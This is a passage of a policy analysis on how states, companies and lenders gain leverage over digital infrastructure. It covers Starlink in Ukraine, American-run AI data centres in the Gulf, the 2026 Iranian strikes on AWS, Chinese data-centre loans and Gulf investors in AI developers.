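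Washington could not have cut off Starlink the way it cut off the imagery, because it wasn't the only one paying. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said his ministry is a party to the commercial contract (Interfax-Ukraine, *Poland buys Starlink terminals for Ukraine, to pay subscription fee*). By September 2025 Ukraine had more than 50,000 active terminals, of which Poland had supplied over 29,000 (Euromaidan Press, *Poland keeps footing the bill for Starlink in Ukraine*, 2025). Ukrinform's *Poland reveals cost of Starlink terminals for Ukraine* puts the standard subscription at almost 5,500 hryvnias a month, or about $130. At that rate, 29,000 terminals cost roughly $45 million a year, close to the $50 million that Polish officials usually cite.

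Musk told the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, that Poland's contribution was "a tiny fraction of the cost", according to Notes from Poland's *Rubio and Musk criticise Polish foreign minister in dispute over Ukraine Starlinks* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with Poland supplying more than half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, unless Musk was counting the cost of building and running the whole network.

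Ukraine's dependence on Polish money for Starlink is also risky. In August 2025 the Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a package of laws that included the Starlink funding, and Ukraine had to wait for a separate law to guarantee it. A year later Sikorski threatened to reconsider the payments unless Starlink stopped discriminating against Polish users. It had dropped Poland from its European communications region, which could raise Polish users' costs (Meduza, *Poland’s foreign minister just threatened to defund Ukraine’s Starlink lifeline*, 2026). Sikorski wanted a concession from SpaceX, but Ukraine's soldiers would have suffered most if Poland had stopped paying. Musk had good reason to doubt the threat, since Poland badly wants Ukraine to hold off Russia.

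### The speed limit of October 2026

In mid-October 2026 Ukrainian units found that Starshield, the military version of Starlink, now dropped the connection whenever a terminal moved faster than 160 kilometres an hour. *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (The Insider, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that the change came without warning and disrupted a number of missions. Ukraine was using Starshield to control interceptor drones that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones. The attack drones fly at more than 400 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor kept under the limit could not catch them.

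By 16 October Ukraine was in talks with SpaceX and the Pentagon to lift the limit on Starlink speeds, but Beskrestnov said Ukraine could only guess who would decide. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield. Trump said he had not ordered any restriction and doubted that Musk had either. The Pentagon did not answer questions (ABC News' *Presidential adviser says Ukraine is in talks to lift speed limit* (2026)). On 24 October Zelensky announced that speeds were back to normal, and Musk said SpaceX itself had throttled Starlink (CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026)). He said it did so because Ukraine's military had broken the terms of service by using the civilian network for offensive drone attacks (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Owner Elon Musk Acknowledges Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026)).

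If so, this was a company enforcing its contract, perhaps to change how Ukraine used the network, not a government seeking a diplomatic concession. But a breach on the civilian network does not explain a limit on the military one, which Beskrestnov said Ukraine did not use over Russian territory. He thought the decision was political. Relations with Washington were bad at the time, partly because Trump had agreed to import Russian diesel, and Zelensky was complaining of a breakdown in Western intelligence sharing. Agreeing to the ceasefire proposal in Jeddah did not get Ukraine a dependable supply.

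The episode also shows how little Ukraine had replaced. In March 2025 the French satellite company Eutelsat was talking to the EU about serving Ukraine, and it claimed to match Starlink's coverage and response times in Europe. But its low-orbit network had about 600 satellites against Starlink's 7,000, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Reuters: Telecoms company Eutelsat in talks with EU* (2025). Users of each satellite share its capacity, so carrying the traffic of an army with tens of thousands of terminals is much harder than covering a country. Poland, meanwhile, kept adding Starlink terminals. It had ordered about 24,600 by the end of 2024 and had supplied more than 29,000 by September 2025. When the speed limit came, nineteen months after the imagery cutoff, Ukraine's drone operations still relied mainly on Starshield. The two remedies Beskrestnov described were getting SpaceX to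 lift the limit and switching to its far more expensive package for aircraft.

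## American-run AI data centres in the Gulf states

American companies plan to run very large numbers of AI chips on the Gulf states' land and with their electricity. This puts the Gulf states in a stronger position than Ukraine, which had no physical control over the American satellites it relied on. But the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can't import those chips without US export licences, so each side has something it could withhold. The US government has already used the licences to bargain. No Gulf government has publicly threatened an American data centre, and the worst interruption so far came from Iranian drones.

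### Who pays for the data centres, runs them and uses them

Trump announced agreements with both countries on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). At full capacity, it could use a quarter as much power as the UAE now uses, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

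G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with several American companies. The terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserve the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments promise to tighten checks on customers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the host state and the main local investor are almost the same party.

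The first stage of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to American chips. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

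Little of this is running yet. In December 2026, G42's subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The buildings were only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

Humain, backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is the kingdom's counterpart to G42. It plans more than 6 GW of data centre capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors in September, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

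| Project | Who builds and pays | Operator | Intended users | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, 5 GW | A consortium that G42 leads | G42 with American companies | American cloud companies and approved providers | Mostly unbuilt |
| Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the campus | G42 and its partners | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI's customers, Emirati agencies and companies | First 200 MW built and under test |
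| Humain's Saudi data centres, over 6 GW | Humain, with state and outside money | Humain with foreign partners | Saudi and foreign customers | On schedule, according to Humain |
| AWS data centres in the UAE and Bahrain | Amazon | Amazon | Banks, payment firms, delivery apps and others | Badly damaged in the war |

### Chip licences as bargaining tools

The Gulf states have needed American licences for the best AI chips since 2023. Under preliminary terms that Reuters reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. But the agreement did not remove the licence requirement, and the US government took months to approve the first shipments.

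In early October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal was stuck, partly because Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the UAE to settle its own investments in the United States first. About a week later Bloomberg reported the first licences under the agreement, for several billion dollars' worth of chips. They followed firm Emirati plans to invest a matching amount on American soil, and none of them were for G42. (Microsoft has since said that it received a licence for its own Emirati data centres in September.)

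G42 had to wait for approval until November, when the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed it and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Bureau of Industry and Security monitors compliance.

Whether this counts as coercion is debatable. The UAE did not yet have the chips, so Washington was withholding a benefit rather than imposing a loss, and a seller may normally ask for something in return. The case for calling it coercion is stronger after May, because by then the UAE had a deal and G42 was building in reliance on it. Each month of delay meant G42 had more money tied up in a site without chips.

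Security concerns could explain part of the delay, since American officials worried that chips sent to the Gulf would end up in China. They also explain why Washington wanted G42 to give up Chinese technology. But they don't explain the demand for matching investment, because investment in the United States doesn't stop chips from being smuggled out of Abu Dhabi. For that part of the bargain, Washington was using a security licence to get an economic concession.

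Washington got the concession within about five months, but the UAE probably gave up little, since it has a great deal of money to invest abroad and much of it would have gone into American technology anyway. Cutting AI ties with China was a larger sacrifice. In CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written shortly before the Iran war, Yacoubian and Zabin attribute G42's withdrawal from Chinese technology to American pressure. They also argue that China remains a workable alternative for both Gulf states, since it leads in open models and did not tightly control chip exports at the time. That alternative may also have helped the Gulf states by giving Washington a reason to approve the chips before they turned to Beijing.

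The licences leave Washington with considerable leverage. A GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the rack's other equipment, so 35,000 of them would use about 70 MW. That is a third of the two finished buildings and under 2% of the planned campus, which would need about 2.5 million such chips. American operators need their own licences for the chips they bring. If a host state antagonised Washington halfway through construction, Washington could refuse further licences and leave the host with a large, expensive and empty building.

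### The threat over digital taxes

The US government has also threatened to restrict chip exports over digital taxes, an issue unrelated to security. Several countries tax the revenue that large online companies, most of them American, earn from local users. On 25 August 2025, Trump wrote on social media that countries with digital taxes or similar rules would face extra tariffs and export restrictions on "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" unless they removed those measures.

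Trump's threat was plainly coercive in form. He said what the governments would lose, they knew what he wanted, and any of them could have complied by repealing a tax. But the threat was weaker than it looked. Four days earlier, the EU had said in a joint statement with Washington that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. A ban would have cost Nvidia those sales, and it would not have affected chips already installed.

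Britain and France still had their digital taxes at the end of the year, and Washington had not carried out the chip threat. Canada dropped its tax, but in June, after Trump broke off trade talks and before he mentioned chips. Tariffs seem to have been the more effective threat. The chip threat might work better against a country like the UAE, which has half-built data centres and has promised its ministries that they will soon be running.

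### What a Gulf government could do to an operator

The host state supplies the land, electricity and permits, decides which foreign engineers get visas, and commands the police who can enter the building. When one of AWS's Emirati data centres caught fire in March 2026, the fire department shut off both the mains power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to the company's update in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The firefighters were doing their job, but a government that wanted to put pressure on Amazon could use the same authority to keep the power off for as long as it liked.

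The host government could also act less openly. The Abu Dhabi campus will compete with air conditioning for electricity every summer. If the government told OpenAI and Oracle to run the campus at half power through August, the companies could not easily tell whether the reason was an electricity shortage or political pressure.

Physical access could also help a host state steal a model's weights. If OpenAI serves its newest model from Abu Dhabi, a copy of the weights has to be there. Modern AI chips can keep weights encrypted while the model runs, which makes copying harder, but a state that holds the building has time and skilled people to try to get past the encryption. If it succeeded, it would have a working model and the chips to run it on. The theft would be serious, but hard to use for coercion. Once the host has a copy, it can't convincingly give it back, so Washington would gain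 little by conceding.

Brookings makes the best-known argument that host states could gain a more lasting kind of leverage. If a significant part of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the host states "may acquire structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions. They could use it in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the United States would find it hard to escape because moving is so costly. Brookings cautiously compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. The claim is best read as a possibility, because the paper is meant to set out questions for later research and gives no example of a host that has used such leverage.

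The argument is weak at the present scale. If Stargate UAE's $30 billion is spread evenly across its capacity, the finished 200 MW accounts for about $6 billion. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Losing two buildings in Abu Dhabi would inconvenience OpenAI and Oracle but would hardly change American foreign policy.

The funding also favours the Americans. Vernon's obsolescing bargain fits Amazon, which invested its own money in its Gulf data centres. It fits OpenAI much less well because a consortium led by the host's own company, G42, is building the Stargate UAE campus. If Abu Dhabi closed the campus to punish Washington, G42 would lose the income from it and probably its reputation as a landlord.

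Washington could respond by stopping the next shipment of chips, and the operators could stop updating the models. The UAE also relies on American forces for protection. Stargate UAE's site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted repeatedly in the war. The UAE government would therefore have to think carefully before starting a dispute over electricity prices.

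This could change if the campus reached 5 GW. At the same cost per gigawatt it would be worth $150 billion, and if American developers were then training their best models there, they could lose their lead over a competitor if it closed for even a month. More than half the world's computing power is in the United States, and Brookings notes that new American data centres still get power faster than those in most countries. Yacoubian and Zabin therefore seem to go too far when they say that cheap energy is making the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI. But local opposition to data centres in the United States is growing, and each one it blocks makes the Gulf sites a little more valuable.

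The host state may not need to threaten anyone, because American companies that earn money in the Gulf have their own reasons to ask Washington to keep relations friendly. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies in November 2026, while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a stake in its next financing round.

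### Which work could move elsewhere

The faster an operator can do the same work elsewhere, the less a host can gain by closing a data centre. That speed varies a lot by workload, and the times below are rough estimates.

| Workload | What ties it to the Gulf | Time to move |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from users in many countries | Slightly faster replies | Hours or days, if other sites have spare chips |
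| Training a large model | A huge cluster of connected chips | Hours for the files; months or more to find a free cluster |
| A local company's systems, with backups abroad | Habit and cost | Days to weeks |
| Data that must by law stay in the country | The law | Not until a local site reopens or the law changes |

The American and Emirati governments advertise the campus as close to users because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. This is a modest advantage for most AI services. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and return. Somebody waiting several seconds for a chatbot to finish its answer would barely notice that delay. It matters more in a spoken conversation or when controlling a machine.

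Training doesn't need to happen near its users, and the files are easy to move. A saved training run for a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill about 45 terabytes, at the usual sixteen bytes per parameter, and a 100-gigabit connection could carry that in an hour. It is harder to find tens of thousands of idle chips at the other end. Justin Copie, who runs an American company that resells AWS services, said in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. His business depends on Amazon building more of it, but few people in the industry would disagree with him.

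Brookings is right that relocation could be slow, but the problem is mainly a lack of spare capacity. An American developer that kept 20% of its chips free, or could pause less urgent research, would lose little from the closure of one foreign site, while one already using all its chips would have to stop some of its work.

### The strikes of March 2026

The Iran war showed what can happen when a Gulf data centre suddenly stops. On 1 March 2026, Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks by sending drones and missiles at targets in neighbouring countries. Drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain. AWS's statements in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* describe structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fighting the fires. Staff had to evacuate.

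AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. Zones in a region can be up to 100 kilometres apart, which is far enough for a flood or power failure at one to miss the others, and close enough for them to keep identical copies of data continuously up to date. The list of shared disasters that AWS designs against includes earthquakes, fires and tornadoes, but not deliberate attacks.

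AWS's UAE region has three zones. When the first lost power, the storage service, S3, kept working normally, as designed, according to the company's update in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). After a second zone failed, attempts to store and retrieve data began to fail at a high rate.

Losing two of a region's three zones is much worse than losing one, partly because the remaining zone has too little capacity. Suppose customers in the region need 90 units of computing, and the operator wants to survive the loss of one zone. Each zone then needs capacity for 45 units, so that any two can carry the full load. If two fail, the third can carry only half of it.

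The other reason is that copies of a database have to agree. Many databases keep three copies of each record, one in each zone, and accept a change only when at least two of them confirm it. If one zone fails, the other two can still agree. If two fail, the third can't detect whether they are destroyed or merely unreachable. They might still be accepting changes, so the third zone generally has to stop accepting any. Otherwise a bank could end up with two versions of the same account. Services can therefore stop even though the third zone's machines still work.

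The third zone kept operating normally at first, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the other two (Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*). The outage affected rented computers, storage and databases, which are the basic components of most online businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists disruptions at Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, an app for taxis and deliveries.

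### How long recovery took

AWS warned at once that repairs would be slow (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). By 3 March it was telling customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia. Bahrain had lost only one zone by then, and most customers there followed the advice before a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

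On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, notes that AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had stayed up in March. AWS promised its next report on Bahrain in early 2027. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes AWS as saying it had "exhausted every option" for the data left there.

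Most customers had resumed operations long before that by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions, though AWS is the only source for "most" and has given no numbers. The episode suggests that customers can move ordinary cloud work out of a country in weeks, while the data centres may take a year or more to come back. This weakens the position of a host that hopes to use relocation costs as leverage. Some customers won't return once they have moved to Frankfurt and rewritten their systems.

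Customers whose data had to stay in the country were in a much worse position. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that some banks, hospitals and public agencies could not legally move to a working region abroad and had to endure the outage. Governments usually adopt such rules to protect data from foreign interference, but in this war the rules made the data easier to destroy.

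The strikes are a limited guide to what would happen at an AI campus. AWS had dozens of other regions with room for the Gulf's banks and delivery apps. If 1 GW of the newest AI chips went offline, the operator would struggle to find a replacement of that size anywhere. But an AI developer that stores copies of its weights elsewhere would lose computing capacity but keep the model, which is easier to recover from than losing a hospital's only records.

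### An attack by a third party

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it hit the Bahrain facility because AWS ran American military work there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an American military contractor, said that the more sensitive military workloads stay in the United States, though some contractors' data may have been affected. Whether or not AWS ran military work in Bahrain, Amazon could not have got its servers back by giving Iran what it wanted. The strikes were retaliation, and perhaps also an attempt to deny the facilities to the American military.

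Iran came closer to coercion in April, when its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran could use a threat like that to demand, for instance, that the UAE stop hosting American forces. But the leverage would come from Iran's weapons. Foreign ownership matters only because it gives Iran a reason to choose one building over another.

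The war affected bargaining between the UAE and the United States. Gulf governments had marketed their countries as safe places to invest, and Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for them. They now need American air defence more than before, which weakens their bargaining position. But American data centres also give the United States assets of its own to defend in the Gulf. Yacoubian and Zabin expected computing power to bind the United States to the region much as oil did. If they are right, the UAE may gain more from the protection that comes with hosting American chips than it could by threatening to switch them off.

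### Changes of plan since the war

So far, nobody has publicly pulled out. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said the major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Speakers at such events have good reason to sound confident, but later evidence supports them. Khazna finished its two buildings and is preparing the next phase, and Amazon is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE.

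Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plan for the campus. Most of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. The first phase would go ahead at its existing site with some extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Both accounts may be accurate, since the part under construction has hardly changed.

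Dispersing the data centres should help a great deal against drones, because Iran would have to hit many defended sites to do the damage it could now do at one. It would not make the American and Emirati governments less able to put pressure on each other, because all the sites would still be in the UAE, use Emirati electricity and need American chips.

Keeping a copy of data in another country is probably the most useful protection for the banks and hospitals that use these data centres. Christian thinks Gulf governments may have to change their data laws to allow this. The Gulf states have been promoting "digital embassies", in which a foreign government's data stays under that government's law wherever the machines are, and they could ask for the same treatment abroad. A Dubai bank with its backup in Frankfurt would survive another drone strike, but without such an arrangement it could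 lose access to the backup if the EU sanctioned it.

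## Pressure from lenders, shareholders and promised investment

The Gulf states can put pressure on American AI companies with money as well as with land and electricity, because their sovereign wealth funds own shares in several of these companies. Many poorer countries are themselves exposed to financial pressure, because their national data centres were built with foreign loans. A lender or shareholder can call in its money or refuse to provide more, but it usually can't switch anything off, because it has no administrator account and no police to send into the building.

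### What Chinese loan contracts allow

China is the world's largest official creditor, and its state banks have paid for government data centres in Africa and the Pacific. Their contracts are usually secret, but for *How China Lends* (2021), Gelpern, Horn and colleagues collected the full text of 100 from official registers, gazettes and parliamentary websites. The contracts date from 2000 to 2020, cover 24 developing countries and are worth $36.6 billion. In 84 of them the lender is the Export-Import Bank of China (Eximbank) or the China Development Bank (CDB). The researchers compared the Chinese contracts with 142 loans to Cameroon from 28 other lenders. They used Cameroon because it was the only developing country that had published all its project loans.

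A loan contract lists events of default, which let the lender demand the whole debt at once (acceleration). The most common is a missed payment, and a cross-default clause adds defaults on debts to other lenders. Every Eximbank and CDB contract had a cross-default clause, but so did every commercial loan in the comparison group and 62% of the loans from OECD governments.

Other terms were much less common in other lenders' contracts. All the Chinese contracts signed after 2014 contained or referred to a confidentiality clause, and most of these forbade the borrower to reveal the terms unless the law required it. Only two of the 142 loans from other lenders had anything similar. The sample included only eight CDB contracts. About half of them allowed the bank to declare a default if the borrower's government acted against Chinese companies in the country, and all eight made a break in diplomatic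 relations with China an event of default. Two loans from India's export-import bank had a similar clause. Gelpern told Devex that there was no single "smoking gun clause", and that the lenders' bargaining power came from the combination of terms.

Gelpern and colleagues did not systematically study how lenders use these clauses, but they describe a case in Argentina. CDB was financing a $2 billion railway project there under a contract that let it cancel the loan if Argentina cancelled a separate $4.7 billion loan for two dams in Patagonia. When a new government tried to stop the dams on environmental grounds, CDB threatened to cancel the railway loan, and the government quickly gave way. This was coercion by a lender, but the concession protected a Chinese construction project and had nothing to do with foreign policy.

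Lenders don't always use the power they have. In 2013 Russia lent Ukraine money on terms that apparently let it demand early repayment if Ukraine fell behind on its debts to Gazprom, the Russian state gas company. Ukraine fell behind, but Russia didn't sue until Ukraine had stopped paying the loan itself. Lenders other than China have also used such power. In 2006 the World Bank froze an account holding Chad's oil revenue after Chad changed its law on how to spend the money. The two sides settled within the year, and a later review judged the account ineffective as a policy tool.

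### How a default on a data centre loan would work

Suppose CDB lent a government $420 million for a national data centre, repayable in fourteen yearly instalments of $30 million plus 5% interest. After four years the government still owes $300 million, and its next payment is $45 million. The contract requires the government to keep at least that much in an account that CDB controls. About 30% of the Chinese contracts in the sample required a special account of some kind.

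The government then announces that it will recognise Taiwan and break with Beijing. Under the CDB clause, an announcement by either government is enough to trigger a default, so Beijing could also trigger one. CDB can then demand the $300 million immediately. If the account works like one that CDB set up with a Venezuelan state bank, CDB can take the $45 million without notice. To collect the other $255 million, it would have to go to arbitration and then find government assets abroad that it could legally seize, which would probably take years.

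The data centre would keep running throughout. Gelpern and colleagues found little evidence that Chinese state banks routinely take physical infrastructure as collateral. The government would worry more about its other debts. If it owed $2 billion to other lenders whose contracts also had cross-default clauses, some could demand early repayment too. Most would probably wait, since a rush for repayment could leave them all with less, but the government would find new loans expensive or impossible to get.

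CDB might do better not to call in the loan. It could waive the default for three months at a time while the government reconsidered, and the confidentiality clause would help keep the arrangement secret.

The government would have one advantage over a customer who loses a cloud service, because it could repay the loan with money from any source. A country that welcomed the break with Beijing could lend the government $300 million within a few months, but could not replace a bank's core software in that time. Refinancing is less realistic when the debt is large relative to the economy. For example, Sierra Leone's loan from Eximbank and another Chinese bank for a port was worth 15% of the country's annual output.

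### Chinese-financed data centres in Papua New Guinea and Senegal

Papua New Guinea borrowed about $53 million from Eximbank for a government network and data centre. The state telephone company, Telikom, had contracted the Chinese company Huawei in 2010 to build them. The terms of the loan are unknown, according to AidData, the American research lab that also gathered the contracts for *How China Lends*.

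The data centre opened in Port Moresby in 2018 and performed badly. RNZ's *Chinese-built data centre in PNG exposed weakness* (2020) describes a review that found outdated encryption and weak firewall settings. According to the NZ Herald, the review concluded "with high confidence" that outsiders could easily intercept the data, and found that the security settings would not detect remote access. Papua New Guinea's cybersecurity centre commissioned the review, but a contractor hired by the Australian government wrote it, and Australia competes with China for influence in the country. By 2020 the data centre was "barely operational", according to an Australian newspaper quoted in Griffith University's *PNG, tech, and the modern cargo cult*, but Papua New Guinea still owed the $53 million.

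These flaws would have been useful for spying but not for coercion. A threat to cut off the data centre would have put little pressure on the government, which hardly used it. In March 2026 Telikom launched a separate "sovereign AI" data centre, and its chief executive said the country's data had been stored offshore for many years (Vela (2026), *PNG Launches Sovereign AI Data Centre to Boost Digital Independence*).

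Senegal planned to depend on its data centre much more. In June 2021 its government announced that it would move all its data and digital platforms to a new centre in Diamniadio, near Dakar. State-owned companies such as the electricity supplier Senelec were to move their data there too. Huawei built the centre with an Eximbank loan of $83.3 million, according to AidData. Developing Telecoms gives $18.2 million, but this looks like a conversion error, because the same article puts the cost at 46 billion CFA francs, then worth about $83 million.

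Senegal's state IT agency manages the centre, so neither Eximbank nor Huawei should be able to lock the ministries out by closing an account. Huawei also provided technical support, and withdrawing it could cause problems over months or years. China may have more influence through future loans than through existing ones, because a government that expects to borrow again has a reason to stay on good terms with the bank even if no contract requires it. Eximbank had already lent Senegal 530 million yuan in 2015 for an earlier network that included another data centre in Diamniadio (AidData).

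There is no public sign that China has made a political demand over either data centre. Both countries borrowed from Eximbank, so their contracts may not include CDB's clause on diplomatic relations. But given the secrecy of these loans, a private warning to a finance ministry might never become public, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring.

### Gulf shareholders in American AI companies

The most important Gulf investor in AI is MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala launched in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Saudi Arabia's Humain among the investors in leading American developers. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, so xAI's investors gained an interest in SpaceX.

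| Developer | Gulf investors | What they have invested or hold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX, QIA | MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion in November 2026; QIA joined three funding rounds |
| OpenAI | MGX | MGX helped lead a $122 billion round |
| xAI and its owner, SpaceX | MGX, QIA, Humain, Kingdom Holding | MGX joined a $20 billion round for xAI; Kingdom Holding and its founder's private office own 0.63% of SpaceX |

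The MGX figures come from Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The figures for Kingdom Holding, Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's company, come from The Circuit's *Gulf wealth funds poised to profit from Anthropic, SpaceX IPOs*.

These sums are huge but buy only small shares of the companies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street’s Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) calls Gulf investors "the backbone" of SpaceX's stock market listing in June. SpaceX raised $75 billion and was worth $1.78 trillion, so even an investor who bought every share on offer would have owned about 4% of the company.

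MGX probably owns between 1% and 3% of Anthropic. Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares were worth about $1.6 trillion in total at the price used to calculate the $20 billion gain. The stake must therefore be above 1%, and the prices of the earlier funding rounds make a stake above 3% unlikely.

Anthropic's rules give shareholders like MGX very little control. Since the company's listing in November 2026, its seven co-founders have jointly held a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Holders of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, so an investor with 2% of the company would have about 1% of the votes. Ordinary shareholders could decide a vote if most of the founders failed to agree, because the special share's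 votes would then be divided in the same proportions as theirs, but MGX would still be a small minority among them (Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026)).

Amazon and Google mostly hold a class of Anthropic shares that normally has no vote. Amazon nevertheless helped bring about the withdrawal of Fable in June 2026, when its chief executive took a warning to the Treasury Secretary. It helped that Amazon had researchers who could test the model and a chief executive whom the Treasury Secretary would listen to, and neither depends on owning voting shares. The UAE's national security adviser can presumably reach senior American officials too.

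### Refusing the next funding round

Investors have more influence before they pay than afterwards. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds. In July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder. Amodei had argued earlier that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He now wrote that keeping all bad people from benefiting was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", and that he was "not thrilled" about the change. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) treats the message as a sign that AI companies may find such money hard to avoid.

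QIA invested in Anthropic's next funding round two months later and in two more after that, according to Zawya. So the need for money changed the company's policy, but nobody has shown that a Gulf investor asked for anything in return besides shares.

If MGX refused to invest again, the immediate effect on Anthropic would now be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that by October the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It also took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Other investors could replace MGX fairly easily. The announcement of the $65 billion round in May, published by the Singaporean fund GIC (2026), lists MGX as one of eighteen "significant investors", besides the firms that led it.

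Investors could have more leverage over Anthropic over several years, since it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If many of them withdrew together, it might have to build more slowly or borrow on worse terms. But its existing models would keep running, and MGX, as an investor, would be damaging its own investment. A weaker developer with $3 billion in the bank and losses of $500 million a month would have to find new money within six months, and an investor who knew this could ask for a great deal.

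MGX could also sell its shares. The sale might lower the share price and upset employees who hold shares, but Anthropic would lose no cash because the buyer would pay MGX. Abu Dhabi has much stronger leverage over a company that needs its land and electricity as well as its money. OpenAI is in that position, with MGX as a shareholder and G42 as the builder of its Emirati data centre.

### Whether the Iran war made Gulf investors pull back

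The Iran war gave Gulf governments a reason to keep their money at home. On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the war, Mills, Uppal and Maccioni reported for Reuters that three Gulf states were reviewing their foreign investments, citing an anonymous Gulf official who said the states might sell assets or go back on investment pledges. The UAE said its plans had not changed. Some governments were also checking whether they could escape contracts through force majeure clauses, which excuse a party when an event such as a war prevents it from performing (The Express Tribune's *Financial strain from ME war force Gulf countries to rethink investments*).

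Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar had together promised to invest about $3 trillion in the United States. Telegrafi's *Trouble for Trump* suggests that changing those plans could have put pressure on Trump to end the war. The timing of the leak fits that idea, but the official talked about covering losses and made no demand, so ordinary budget trouble explains the review at least as well.

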